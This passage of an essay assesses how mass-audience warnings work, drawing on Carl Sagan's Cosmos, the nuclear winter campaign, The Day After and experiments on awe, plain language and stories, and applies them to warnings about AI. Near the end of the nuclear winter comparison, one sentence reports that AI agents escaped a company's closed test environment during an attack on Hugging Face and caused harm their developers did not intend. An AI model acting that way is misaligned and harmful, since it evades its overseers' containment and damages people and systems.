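This is partly the knowledge-gap model, but Sagan also wanted everyone to have what he called a "baloney detector", and he told his television audience that arguments from authority are worthless. A public that took this advice would be harder to frighten with a list of eminent signatories, and would ask the Center for AI Safety for its reasons. Sagan even worried about awe, his own favourite emotion, and complained that pseudoscience succeeds by "casually pressing our awe buttons". *Cosmos* evoked awe too. He would have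 defended the series by saying that its claims were true and that it showed viewers how scientists had discovered them. That is a good defence, though a viewer can enjoy the awe and ignore the method.

### How many people watched, and what it did to them

People who credit Sagan with great influence often fail to distinguish between how many people he reached, whether he inspired particular individuals, and whether he changed what the general public believed.

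Sagan clearly reached a large audience. Morrison puts the audience for *Cosmos* at more than 400 million people in dozens of countries, and the book of the series spent 70 weeks on the *New York Times* bestseller list. The host who introduced Sagan (1986) at an MIT symposium called it the most widely watched series in the history of American public television, a record it held until Ken Burns's series on the Civil War in 1990. But the 400 million accumulated over many years and presumably include people who saw only one episode or part of one, so the figure doesn't show how many were still watching in the thirteenth week, when Sagan discussed nuclear war.

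There is abundant evidence that Sagan inspired individuals, mostly from people who loved him. Druyan, his widow, liked to tell of a railway porter in Washington who refused Sagan's money, saying "You gave me the universe." Morrison lists doctoral students who became leading planetary scientists, and mentions countless others in all walks of life who trace their interest in science to Sagan. This testimony has some value, because people usually know what excited them at twelve, even if they can't know whether they would have become astronomers anyway. But viewers who felt nothing, or who felt despair, had no reason to tell anyone.

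Sagan's mail came from a less flattering sample of his audience. So many strangers sent him theories that he kept a file for them under "F/C", for "fissured ceramics", his polite term for crackpots. One correspondent claimed to have an alien locked in his basement, and another wrote from prison about a new planet. Sagan also received death threats, and his secretary had an alarm button on her desk. In 1981 she took a call from a man who believed Sagan was interfering with people's brains and should lose a hand for it. These people weren't typical viewers either, but even a gentle, hopeful broadcast to an enormous audience will reach some people who are unwell.

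Finding out whether *Cosmos* changed public attitudes would have taken a survey of viewers and non-viewers before and after the series. Viewing figures and fan mail can't show such a change, and general opinion polls from the period can't separate the effect of the series from that of other events. Between the first episode and the last, Americans elected Ronald Reagan, and arms spending and hostile rhetoric then escalated. If fear of nuclear war rose after that, these events would explain it better than a television programme.

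The fate of Sagan's own causes is indirect and discouraging evidence about whether popular science can win political support. Planetary exploration should have benefited most from *Cosmos*, because he had made it look like the best thing human beings do. Yet within a year of the broadcast, Reagan's officials were threatening to switch off Voyager 2 before it reached Uranus. NASA's planetary programme was cut for a decade, and in 1993 Congress cancelled the agency's search for extraterrestrial intelligence. *Cosmos* had hundreds of millions of viewers, but they did not become a lobby for this work, though the cuts might have been deeper without Sagan.

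Sagan knew about this gap before he made the series. In *Broca's Brain* he recalled a senator explaining why Congress kept rejecting new planetary missions. Although *Star Wars* and *Star Trek* were hugely popular, the public had not written to Congress in support of real spacecraft. Voters who expect AI to end humanity but leave it off their list of top issues behave similarly.

### The Sagan effect

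Scientists sometimes speak of the "Sagan effect", the suspicion that a researcher who is popular with the public can't be much good at research. This suspicion could influence who warns the public about AI. Academics with nothing to sell might be easier to believe than the widely distrusted leaders of AI companies, but they would also lose the most if colleagues punished them for going on television.

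Sagan's career contains two apparent examples. Harvard refused him tenure in the late 1960s, and Morrison thinks concern about his wish for a larger public role contributed to the decision. In 1992 he was one of about 60 nominees for the National Academy of Sciences, the most prestigious scientific body in the United States. Some members objected, which forced a debate and a full vote, in which he needed two thirds and got barely half. Two years later the Academy gave him a medal for his services to the public, which Morrison interprets as partial compensation.

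It's less clear that fame was the reason. The members who opposed him argued that he hadn't achieved enough in research, and even Morrison, who sides with him, reports that most colleagues considered his research record "adequate if not compelling". Sagan was known for ideas and quick estimates, and usually left the details to others. He had also just made a public mistake when he warned in 1990 that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might damage the climate far away. Morrison believes that enemies and jealousy kept him out. He may be right, but the Academy's deliberations are secret, and a member who resented Sagan's fame was unlikely to say so in the debate.

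Sagan's career alone can't show whether publicity generally harms scientists' careers. To find out, researchers would have to compare scientists with similar publication records who do and don't speak to the public, and see who gets promoted or elected. They would also need to account for journalists' preference for calling scientists who are already successful, which could make publicity seem to help careers even if it did some harm.

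Sagan's own field became more welcoming to scientists who worked with the press. Cornell hired him when Harvard wouldn't, partly because it wanted professors who might become stars. *Time*'s 1980 cover story on him reported that some colleagues found him egotistical and careless about the line between fact and speculation, but judged that these critics were probably a minority. In the 1960s he had been almost alone among space scientists in working with the press. By the 1980s the American Astronomical Society employed a full-time press officer, and NASA was looking for project scientists willing to talk to reporters.

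## Nuclear winter and The Day After: an earlier warning to a mass audience

In the autumn of 1983, Americans received two warnings about nuclear war within three weeks. On 30 October, Carl Sagan told readers of a Sunday magazine that smoke from burning cities could darken and freeze much of the planet, an effect he and his colleagues called nuclear winter. On 20 November, ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. Newspapers had argued about the film for weeks, so psychologists and pollsters had time to question people before the broadcast as well as after it. As a result, we know more about how the film affected its audience than about the effects of most AI warnings.

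### From a dust storm on Mars to a frozen Earth

The idea of nuclear winter began with observations of Mars. When the Mariner 9 spacecraft arrived there in 1971, a dust storm covered the whole planet. The dusty air was warmer than usual and the ground was much colder, because the dust absorbed sunlight before it reached the surface. Powell's (2023) master's thesis, *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, describes how Sagan and two colleagues then studied whether large volcanic eruptions could have a similar effect on Earth.

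Smoke turned out to matter more than dust. In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that the fires after a nuclear war could cut sunlight at noon by at least half, and possibly by more than 99 per cent. The argument for nuclear winter goes like this:

1. Nuclear explosions set fire to cities, forests and stores of oil and gas.
2. The fires produce huge amounts of soot, which is dark and absorbs sunlight well.
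3. Rain soon washes soot out of the lower atmosphere, but soot that rises into the stratosphere is above the rain. It can stay there much longer and spread around the world.
4. Less sunlight reaches the ground, so temperatures fall.
5. Crops freeze or fail to ripen, and people starve even in countries that no bomb has hit.

Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan, known by their initials as TTAPS, quantified these steps. In their main scenario, a war with the explosive power of 5,000 million tons of TNT reduced sunlight to a few per cent of normal and surface temperatures to −25°C. According to Morrison, they found that smoke from as few as 100 burning cities could cause severe cooling. If so, a country that launched a surprise attack could lose its own harvest even if nobody retaliated.

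Powell describes the research as the work of Sagan's team, but Morrison, who knew several of the researchers, gives Sagan a smaller part in its origins. According to Morrison, Turco and Toon flew to Cornell in late 1982 to recruit Sagan. They wanted his help with the science and with NASA, where Toon and Pollack worked, because officials there objected to research with such obvious political implications.

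### The magazine before the journal

A group of scientists reviewed the findings at a private meeting in April 1983, and the TTAPS team submitted a paper to *Science*, which published it in December. By then, Sagan had already presented the conclusions to the public in *Parade*, a newspaper supplement with 80 million readers by Powell's figure. The day after his article appeared, about 500 scientists, officials and campaigners met in Washington to hear the results, with a hundred media representatives present and a satellite link to scientists in Moscow. A public relations firm helped promote the conference and found artists to illustrate the frozen Earth.

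In *Parade*, Sagan warned readers that what followed would horrify them. He told them psychiatrists call the urge to put such things out of mind "denial", and asked them to resist it. He then explained that neither a home shelter nor a flight to New Zealand would save them. A box headed "Something You Can Do" suggested writing to Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and *Parade* promised to deliver the letters.

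Powell finds a "striking dissonance" between the size of the danger and the size of this remedy. The box gave readers something easy to do, which is more than the last episode of *Cosmos* had offered, but little reason to think it would work. At the conference, an Indonesian member of parliament said that all his country could do was pray. Sagan replied that he could do "a lot more than just pray", but didn't say what. A year later Sagan wrote a second *Parade* article, "We Can Prevent Nuclear Winter", but all its recommendations were for governments.

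In that article, Sagan also justified the publicity by comparing nuclear arsenals to the Doomsday Machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which could deter an enemy only if the enemy knew it existed. This is a good reason to inform both governments, but it doesn't explain why millions of magazine readers had to hear first, unless Sagan expected them to pressure those governments, as the letters suggest he did.

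Powell's claim that Sagan avoided the normal channels of scientific review is too strong, given the April meeting and the paper in *Science*. A fairer objection is that the public heard the most dramatic version of the result before other scientists could check the calculations in print, and that Sagan had then staked his reputation on it. That winter he assured readers of *Foreign Affairs* that there seemed to be no significant disagreement about the conclusions.

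### Milder estimates and a failed forecast

Disagreement soon followed, some of it political. *National Review*, a conservative magazine, called nuclear winter "a fraud", and the physicist Edward Teller debated Sagan before members of Congress. The more damaging challenge came from climate scientists. In 1986, also in *Foreign Affairs*, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider argued that the effects would be more like a nuclear autumn. They expected cooling to vary a great deal from place to place. It could still ruin harvests, particularly after a war in spring, but it would probably not kill everyone.

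A famine on that scale would still be among the worst events in history. But a newspaper reader who learned only that scientists had lowered their estimates could easily conclude that the warning had been a false alarm. Other people never heard about the revision. The historian Paul Edwards, whom Powell quotes, thinks nuclear winter already had a permanent place in the popular imagination by 1986, so the new results made little difference to its cultural importance.

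The Kuwait oil fires did more harm to the theory's reputation. In the autumn of 1990, Iraq threatened to burn Kuwait's oil wells, and Sagan feared that the smoke could damage crops across Asia. Of his four co-authors, only Turco agreed. The other three couldn't see how enough smoke would reach the stratosphere, which is the third step of the argument above. Sagan went public anyway. He claimed only that nobody could rule out major effects on the climate, but most people would hear that as a forecast. Iraqi forces set the wells alight in January 1991. Smoke blackened the sky over Kuwait, but Morrison reports that it had no effect on the climate.

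The failure didn't refute nuclear winter, because burning oil wells in a desert differ from burning cities, but it did show that a great deal of black smoke can stay too low in the atmosphere to matter. Morrison says the episode undermined the credibility of the entire theory, and that Toon and Pollack were especially disillusioned. Sagan and Turco's book on nuclear winter sold only a few thousand copies.

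Recent modelling is alarming again, at least about small wars. A University of Cambridge press release, *Public awareness of 'nuclear winter' too low given current risks, argues expert* (2023), cites research in *Nature Food* and describes a scenario in which nuclear winter kills 225 million people. According to the release, such a war might involve only 0.1 per cent of the American and Russian arsenals. That is equivalent to about 1.6 million tons of TNT, roughly a three-thousandth of the explosive power in the main 1983 scenario. The death toll still depends on how much soot the burning targets would produce and how high it would rise. The TTAPS team split over the same question in the case of Kuwait.

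### The night of the broadcast

*The Day After* follows a doctor, a farming family and an airman in and around Kansas City before, during and after a nuclear attack. The film doesn't make clear which side was to blame, and it doesn't depict nuclear winter. It ends with a message that a real attack would probably be worse. *Remember! it's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) puts the audience at about 100 million, then the largest for a television film.

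Many people expected panic. Psychiatrists advised against watching alone, members of Physicians for Social Responsibility kept the next day free, and several organisations set up telephone lines for distressed viewers. Some viewers were badly upset. One viewer in Houston told the *New York Times* of nearly fainting, and a ten-year-old girl, apparently watching by herself, rang a television station in Washington. But the telephone lines received few calls, and some children asked when the film was supposed to get scary. Overpeck found that many news stories opened with distraught viewers even when they went on to describe just as many calm ones.

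ABC followed the film with a live discussion. Asked whether the film might only cause despair, Sagan told viewers that nuclear winter would make a real war far worse than what they had just seen. Henry Kissinger, a former secretary of state, asked, "Are we to make policy by scaring ourselves to death?"

### What changed in people's minds

Schofield and Pavelchak (*Fallout From The Day After*, 1989) surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and questioned the same people again afterwards. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (*Before and after the day after*, 1986) ran random national telephone surveys on the evening of the broadcast, some before the film and some after. Susan Fiske's review of research on attitudes to nuclear war (*Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, 1986) drew on dozens of other studies of the film.

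| | Schofield and Pavelchak | Crossen and colleagues | Fiske's review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time between the film and the second survey | Not stated in their summary | Hours at most | Minutes to months |
| Salience of nuclear war | Rose | Not reported | Rose, then faded after several weeks |
| Feelings | More passive and depressed | Not reported | More worry and hopelessness, though not in every study |
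| Views on weapons and arms control | Not the focus | No change, but a gain for Reagan | No change |
| Belief that one's own actions could help | Fell | Not reported | No change |
| Action | More people intended to act | No new movement | More people sought information, few did more |

In one of the studies Fiske reviewed, Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman found that the film also made viewers more pessimistic about shelters, food, medical care and their own chances of survival after a nuclear war. They also found that less educated viewers were especially likely to become more worried. Other researchers found that young and politically inexperienced people were the most likely to say they had learned a lot.

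Yet many studies found that viewers' opinions on arms control and defence spending stayed the same. One reason is that there was little room for change. About 77 per cent of Americans already supported a freeze, in which both superpowers would stop building nuclear weapons. The film also didn't address policy, so people could fit it to their existing views. Overpeck describes two families who had demonstrated on opposite sides of the issue. Both saw the film as an argument against nuclear deterrence, but one family called it a slap in the face for complacent people and the other called it propaganda.

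The gain for Reagan, which Crossen and colleagues had not expected, probably has a similar explanation. His secretary of state, George Shultz, appeared on ABC straight after the film and said the United States needed its policy of deterrence because nuclear war was unacceptable. A frightened viewer could find that reassuring. The White House had prepared by giving talking points to officials and friendly columnists.

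### Why the studies disagree

Schofield and Pavelchak concluded that the film and the controversy around it had a "substantial impact", while Crossen and colleagues reported that the film had hardly changed anyone's views. They disagree mostly because they asked about different things. Schofield and Pavelchak asked mainly about feelings, personal expectations and intentions, and they complained that reports of other polls had concentrated on government policy.

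The timing of the surveys also matters, because people had been reading about the film for weeks before the broadcast. Anyone the publicity had already affected would have given the changed answer in a "before" survey taken that evening. Crossen and colleagues could therefore measure the effect of watching the film, but not the combined effect of the film and its publicity. Schofield and Pavelchak started earlier and found that many of the changes appeared equally in people who hadn't watched. They inferred that the publicity had its own effect. It may have, but they had no comparison group that had missed both the film and the news, and relations between the superpowers were getting worse at the time. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner in September, and American missiles were about to arrive in West Germany.

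The disagreement about efficacy is harder to resolve. Fiske, who had read earlier papers by Schofield and Pavelchak, reported no change in people's sense that they could influence matters of war and peace. In 1989, Schofield and Pavelchak reported that this sense had fallen. They may have analysed their data differently by then, or the fall may have been too small for the other studies to detect.

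If people did feel less able to prevent a war, yet more of them intended to try, the simplest explanation is that some despaired while others resolved to do something. A study of American high-school students between 1975 and 1984, which Powell describes, makes this more plausible. Greg Diamond and Jared Bachman found that how often students worried about nuclear war was unrelated to whether they expected humanity to survive. Students who worried often were more interested in government and more inclined to take part in politics, while those who despaired were less so. These correlations are close to those the British study of climate policy found for fear and dread.

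Intending to act also takes no effort. Viewers did ring anti-nuclear organisations, mostly to ask for information, but Fiske found no flood of calls or letters to the government. Overpeck, relying on newspapers, reports that the White House needed a whole day to count its calls, but this is hard to interpret without knowing how many it got on an ordinary day. ABC received about 1,000 calls, roughly one for every 100,000 viewers.

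National polls don't show a jump in alarm either. Powell averaged the answers to 44 poll questions and found that 40 per cent of people thought nuclear war likely or inevitable in 1982, 39 per cent in 1983 and 22.5 per cent by 1991. The one-point drop isn't meaningful, because the questions varied too much in wording and in the period they covered, and most of 1983 had passed before either warning. But the averages fell in the following years, when they should have risen if the two warnings had convinced a large part of the country that war was coming.

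### Telling people about nuclear winter in 2023

*The Day After* mostly made what people already believed more vivid. Paul Ingram of the University of Cambridge tested what happens when people learn something that many of them don't know. In *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control* (2023), he found that few people in Britain or the United States knew much about nuclear winter. According to ScienceAlert, he polled 1,500 people in each country online, and the report was not peer reviewed.

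All participants read invented news reports in which Russia used nuclear weapons against Ukraine, then said how their own side should respond. Half saw infographics about nuclear winter first. IFLScience reports that support for nuclear retaliation in this group was 16 per cent lower in the United States and 13 per cent lower in Britain. The gap was larger among supporters of the governing parties, at 36 per cent for American Democrats and 33 per cent for British Conservatives.

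These are almost certainly relative differences rather than percentage points, because few people supported retaliation. *Risk of nuclear winter underestimated by most people* reports support in the United States at 20.7 per cent among men and 14.1 per cent among women. A 16 per cent relative fall would then mean support of about 19 per cent in one group and 16 per cent in the other. With around 750 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap that size roughly one time in eight. The similar result in Britain makes chance a less likely explanation. The figures for party supporters deserve more caution, because they come from smaller groups and from only one of several ways to divide the sample.

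At least one infographic also showed deaths from the explosions, so the information about nuclear winter may not account for the whole difference. Still, it makes sense that this information would affect people's answers when the film did not. People can agree that nuclear war would be horrible without knowing whether to build more missiles or fewer, but learning that their own side's bombs could cause a famine at home gives them a direct reason not to launch them. However, Ingram asked for answers minutes after people saw the infographics and doesn't appear to have asked again later.

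### What the warnings did to leaders

Claims that *The Day After* changed history are usually about Reagan, who saw it before the public did. Craig (2023) argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to "a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy". Overpeck disagrees, at least about the short term. He quotes Reagan's later admission that the film left him "greatly depressed", but in public Reagan said only that it "didn't say anything we didn't already know".

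There is good evidence that the film upset the president, but much less that it changed what he did. He went ahead with the missiles in Europe, and more than a year passed before the superpowers returned to arms talks. Overpeck also reports that Reagan responded by speeding up research into the Strategic Defense Initiative, his plan to shoot down missiles from space, which Sagan thought dangerous. Like ordinary viewers, Reagan was frightened and turned to a remedy he already favoured. Craig could still be right about the longer term, but the airliner and a NATO exercise that the Soviet military nearly mistook for an attack came that same autumn, and either could have alarmed Reagan even without the film.

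The evidence that the theory of nuclear winter influenced leaders is weaker. Morrison says that it apparently made the Soviet military rethink how to fight a nuclear war, and that many people give it some credit for later treaties to reduce nuclear weapons. He doesn't say how to separate its influence from that of Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985 and wanted such treaties for other reasons too. Sagan led a delegation to meet Pope John Paul II, who afterwards issued a statement against building up nuclear arsenals.

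A warning can matter to a few powerful people even if polls don't change. Showing that it did requires evidence such as diaries and the minutes of meetings, which is different from the evidence needed to show that it roused the public.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Fiske's description of the average American in 1986 would fit many people who answer polls about AI today. On average, people in one city put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetime at about one in three, and most expected to die if one happened. They supported a nuclear freeze, seldom worried, and did nothing about the threat. Fiske compared them to a friend with cancer who had a one-in-three chance of dying and carried on with her normal life. Some people called the friend brave, and others said she was in denial.

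Trippenbach and colleagues see *The Day After* as a success that AI campaigners can't repeat. They argue that people in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that millions remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War, so nuclear war was not abstract to them in the way an AI takeover is. The contrast is real, but Fiske's evidence suggests they overstate it. When researchers asked Americans to describe a nuclear war, the answers contained about twice as much abstract content ("utter destruction") as concrete content. Only activists tended to have detailed images. Trippenbach and colleagues also say that the film changed public opinion, but studies of viewers found that it made people think more about nuclear war without changing their views on policy.

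Viewers who did want to act in 1983 could join the nuclear freeze movement. Hundreds of thousands of people had marched in New York the year before. Freeze groups held viewing parties for the film, handed out discussion guides, and drew more than 500 people to a candlelight vigil in Lawrence, Kansas, where much of the story takes place. The movement also had one simple demand, whereas people alarmed about AI can join PauseAI but disagree about what to ask for. Yet the freeze campaign was already past its peak by November 1983, and the largest television audience a film had ever had didn't revive it.

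The biggest difference from AI is that nobody doubted nuclear weapons would work. Reagan and the people who marched against him agreed that nuclear war would be horrible, and they argued about how to prevent it. People still disagree about whether the danger from AI exists, so a film about AI has to persuade viewers of the threat before it can frighten them. But it may change their views on policy more easily, because many Americans don't yet have a settled opinion on superintelligence, whereas most had made up their minds about a nuclear freeze before they saw *The Day After*.

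In this respect, warnings about AI are more like the warnings about nuclear winter than like the film. In both cases, experts predict a catastrophe that has never happened, other experts dispute their assumptions, and nobody can run the full experiment. Smaller events can still test parts of the argument. Smoke from the Kuwait oil fires didn't rise high enough to cool the climate. In the attack on Hugging Face, AI agents got out of one company's closed test environment and did serious harm that their developers hadn't intended. Both events were far smaller than the predicted catastrophes, in which a hundred cities burn or AI takes control of the world.

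## Experiments on wonder, plain language and story

*The Day After* was a story, while *Cosmos* mixed stories with plain explanations and views of distant galaxies. The popularity of *Cosmos* therefore can't show which of these affected viewers. Psychologists have studied wonder, plain language and story separately, mostly with material unrelated to AI.

### How to produce awe in a laboratory

To study the effects of awe, researchers first need a way to produce it. According to *The proximal experience of awe*, they have asked people to write about a time they felt awe, or shown them pictures, stories, music or videos. Participants then usually rate how much "awe, wonder, amazement" they felt. These methods generally work, but each has limitations. For example, *Effectiveness of Immersive Videos in Inducing Awe* explains that the emotion people recall when they write about a memory can differ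 drastically from the one they felt at the time.

*Building bridges with awe*, a study of prejudice, used a typical procedure. Participants read a definition of awe as a "predominantly positive emotion", which gave the cosmos as one example. They then put on a headset and watched a randomly assigned video, either awe-inspiring or a control, for about five minutes. The definition ensured that everyone understood the word the same way, but it also hinted at what the researchers were looking for. Videos can also stir other emotions, so awe may not be the reason if footage of mountains makes people kinder.

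Researchers can also measure awe through drawings. In *Measuring transformative virtual reality experiences in children’s drawings*, children aged 10 to 12 took a virtual journey through space in a replica rocket brought to their schools. The researchers expected children who felt more awe to draw themselves smaller, which avoids asking them to rate an abstract emotion. But the children also had "astronaut training" before the flight and lessons after it, so it is hard to attribute anything they learned to awe.

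### Curiosity and the sense of being small

Awe seems to make people notice how much they don't know. *Oh, the things you don't know* (2019) reports four experiments with 1,518 people, with predictions recorded in advance. People who watched awe-inspiring videos became more aware of gaps in their knowledge, and people who were more aware of such gaps were more interested in science. Jonathon McPhetres, the researcher, used nature videos and virtual reality, according to the University of Rochester's *Does awe lead to greater interest in science?* The first result is stronger because McPhetres controlled who saw the videos but not who noticed gaps in their knowledge. Curious people may notice more gaps and also like science more, without one causing the other.

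Immersive planetarium films also increase interest in science, and awe helps explain why, according to Dolan (2025) in *A key psychological factor helps explain how planetarium films boost interest*. But the science in a film about space could interest people even without awe.

It's unclear what this means for warnings about AI. A viewer who notices how little she knows might look for more information about superintelligence, or she might decide that nobody knows whether it is dangerous and stop thinking about it.

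Other experiments test whether awe makes people care more about others. *Awe, the Small Self, and Prosocial Behavior* (Piff, Dietze and colleagues, 2015) reports five studies with 2,078 participants. In a nationally representative sample, people who often felt awe were more generous in a game played for money, even after allowing for other emotions such as compassion. In the later experiments, awe made people choose more ethically. Piff and colleagues suggest that awe has these effects because it shrinks people's sense of themselves and their own concerns. *Awe Sparks Prosociality in Children* reports a similar effect in 8- to 13-year-olds, who were more willing to help members of an out-group after an awe-inspiring film clip than after a joyful or neutral one.

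Sagan hoped that seeing Earth as a dot would make people loyal to the whole species. *Why does awe have prosocial effects* (Perlin and Li, 2020) summarises the closest evidence, earlier studies in which awe led people to identify with broad groups such as "humanity". *Creating Ambassadors of Planet Earth* lists videos of Earth from space among the things that can cause awe. But someone can identify with humanity and give money away in a game without becoming more concerned about human extinction.

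Awe might discourage action. If it makes people feel small, it could weaken their belief that anything they do would matter, which the extended parallel process model treats as essential to action. Or it could strengthen their faith in what humanity can do together. An experiment could test these possibilities by measuring personal and collective efficacy after people watch a video of Earth from space.

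Most of this research also concerns pleasant awe, while a warning about superintelligence would presumably produce a more frightening kind. *Not All Awe Is Equal* showed young adults two minutes of either plains, forests and the aurora, or volcanoes, tsunamis and tornadoes. It found that the two kinds of awe had different and unstable effects on aggression. Campaigners therefore can't assume that frightening awe will make people as generous as pleasant awe does.

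*Awe and humility* (Stellar, Gordon and colleagues, 2018) found that awe made people give a more balanced account of their strengths and weaknesses. The one recorded attempt to repeat this, by Bertrand and colleagues in 2024, found no significant difference between awe and a neutral condition. The replication appeared in a student journal, and one failure doesn't refute the original. But humility is closely related to awareness of one's own ignorance, so McPhetres's finding also needs independent replication.

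### The cost of easy reading

Plain language may have the opposite effect from awe on how much people think they know. In *The seduction of easiness*, Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues (2012) report two experiments that varied how difficult scientific arguments seemed. When the arguments seemed easy, lay readers found them more convincing, trusted their own judgement of them more and felt less need to ask an expert, a pattern called the easiness effect.

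There are two plausible explanations. Readers who find a text easy to follow may conclude that the subject is simple, or the ease may make the information feel familiar, which people tend to take as a sign that it's true.

Scharrer and three colleagues later tested the effect with real journalism. *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers* (Fradera, 2017) describes how 73 German adults helped an imaginary friend decide whether medical claims were true, such as the claim that eating chillies lowers blood pressure. Each person read two articles from the popular press and two digests written for experts. Both kinds made people believe the claims more, but the popular articles did so more strongly and also left readers more confident and less likely to want an expert's opinion.

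Chemistry World's *Research has opened the debate on science communication in the post-truth era* objected to the small sample. The sample size matters less here because each person read both kinds of article and so serves as their own comparison. A more serious weakness is that real articles differ in many ways besides difficulty. For example, a tabloid may state its conclusions more firmly.

Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler (2021) controlled the wording in a later experiment, reported in *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts’ Evaluation of Scientific Claims*. They recruited 43 German students who firmly believed that humans cause climate change. Each student read four texts of about 240 words, two attributing climate change to humans and two to the sun or the Earth's orbit. Within each pair, one text was full of technical terms and the other used familiar words, but the claim itself was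 always easy to understand.

| Average rating after reading (1–7) | Welcome claim, easy text | Welcome claim, difficult text | Unwelcome claim, easy text | Unwelcome claim, difficult text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with the claim | 5.63 | 4.79 | 3.16 | 2.95 |
| Author's credibility | 5.40 | 3.95 | 3.26 | 3.02 |
| Confidence in judging from present knowledge | 4.56 | 3.51 | 3.35 | 3.05 |
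| Wish to rely on an expert | 3.88 | 4.86 | 4.67 | 4.40 |

Scharrer and colleagues concluded that easy wording influences people only when they already agree with the claim. If so, a plainly written warning about AI would make worried readers more confident but would not influence sceptics.

The ratings of credibility and experts support this conclusion, but the agreement ratings are less clear when compared with those the students gave before reading. Agreement with welcome claims barely moved after an easy text (from 5.58 to 5.63) and fell after a difficult one (from 5.30 to 4.79). Agreement with unwelcome claims rose after an easy text (from 2.63 to 3.16) and barely moved after a difficult one (from 2.88 to 2.95). The easy text did about half a point better in both cases, which suggests that plain wording may help with sceptics too, though a study of 43 students is too small to settle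 this.

### Videos and the gain in understanding

Most people who come across a warning about AI outside the news probably see it in a video. In *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025) made two animated videos for each of four psychology papers, one narrating the scientific abstract and the other a plain summary. They randomly assigned 179 students to watch either the abstract videos or the summary videos. The last column shows the difference between the two groups in standard deviations, which for the last three rows can be calculated from the published averages.

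| Rating (1–7) | Plain videos | Technical videos | Difference (d) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The summary was easy to understand | 5.68 | 5.13 | 0.67 |
| The study was credible | 5.16 | 4.56 | 0.57 |
| I can judge whether the study is right | 3.52 | 3.11 | 0.31 |
| I can decide without further information | 3.14 | 2.92 | 0.16 |

The effect shrinks as the questions get closer to what someone might do, and the last difference could easily be due to chance. Students who saw the plain videos were also just as interested in watching more on the subject or reading the full paper. Even their average confidence was below the middle of the scale, so calling them "overconfident" would be harsh.

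Plain language also helps readers considerably. In *Straight From the Scientist's Mouth*, an experiment with 166 lay readers, people understood plain summaries of psychology papers more accurately than the original abstracts, found them more credible and felt better able to make a decision. Bredbenner and Simon (2019), in *Video abstracts and plain language summaries are more effective than graphical abstracts*, tested four kinds of summary on 538 people and found that videos and plain-language summaries worked better than published abstracts or diagrams.

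Some of the easiness effect is reasonable, because readers who understand more have good reason to be more confident. But Salzmann and colleagues cite studies in which it also occurred with false claims and with obviously unreliable sources, where the extra trust was unjustified.

In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Indicators of trustworthiness in lay-friendly research summaries*, Jonas, Kerwer and colleagues (2023) gave 1,467 lay readers four short summaries that varied in difficulty and scientific style. Readers trusted the easier texts no more than the harder ones, but a more scientific style increased their trust. This is strong evidence against one part of the effect, a general link between easiness and trust, but the experiment did not measure whether people would consult an expert.

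The easiness effect has proved difficult to counter. Salzmann and colleagues first showed some students a four-and-a-half-minute video about it, which made no difference. In earlier research they describe, telling readers that a claim was controversial made them agree with it less and trust their own decision less, but didn't make them more eager to consult an expert. Warning labels on false claims did make readers more eager to consult one, but easy texts remained more persuasive than difficult ones.

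Consulting an expert helps less with questions about AI than with questions about blood pressure, because experts disagree about superintelligence. One may tell a reader that extinction is likely, and another that the idea is silly. The reassuring claim that "language models only predict the next word" is as easy to read as "everyone dies", and either could leave a reader feeling that she understands the whole question.

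A reasonable response is to keep the plain words and say what is uncertain. *How to Communicate Science* (2024), a review of 171 publications, recommends avoiding jargon, citing expert sources and thinking carefully about how and when to mention scientific disagreement. It also recommends neutral language, which is hard to combine with inspiring awe.

### Being absorbed in a story

Psychologists call being absorbed in a story "transportation". A transported reader pictures the scenes, feels for the characters and loses track of her surroundings. In theory, this makes stories persuasive because she has little attention left for objections, and because events she has vividly imagined feel a little like ones she has lived through. A story can also imply a belief without stating it, which gives her less to argue with.

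The theory would explain why *AI 2027* and its video adaptation drew so many people. To test it properly, researchers would have to give one group a story and another group the same facts in an essay, then measure absorption as well as belief. A before-and-after survey of a film's audience can't separate the effect of the story from the effect of the information in it. The study that found more knowledge and concern among viewers of *An Inconvenient Truth* has this limitation, and much of that film is an illustrated lecture rather than a story.

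Films can also lose their effect quickly, as *The Day After* did when the salience of nuclear war faded after several weeks.

A disaster film also has to fit its catastrophe into two hours, which can make events unrealistically fast. In *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), climate change freezes much of the northern hemisphere within days. Viewers who believe this learn something false, and those who know it's impossible may become more sceptical of slower, more realistic dangers. A film about an AI that conquers the world in an afternoon would carry the same risks.

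### What science fiction does to ideas about AI

Many lay people already have a story in mind when they hear a warning about AI. The Minnesota truck driver mentioned the *Terminator* films, and so did participants in the Engagious focus groups after they learned about the attack on Hugging Face.

Many scholars think such stories do harm. Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022), in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, interviewed 25 academics from fields including computing, literature and AI ethics in the summer of 2020. The academics thought the best-known stories went to extremes, with AI either solving every problem or taking over the world, while the public heard little about its everyday uses, such as caring for elderly people or watering a lawn. All the academics considered this polarisation unhelpful. Chubb and colleagues conclude that the dominant stories "distract and mislead" the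 public.

The interviews can't establish that, because nobody in the study watched a film or answered questions about what they had learned from one. Chubb and colleagues acknowledge that they studied what experts believe about the stories. The experts may be right, but they were speaking two years before ChatGPT, when an AI that could work through a long task alone was much further from reality. The claim about distraction is also hard to reconcile with Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, in which extinction headlines had no consistent effect on concern about present harms, though reading a few headlines is very different from watching films over a lifetime.

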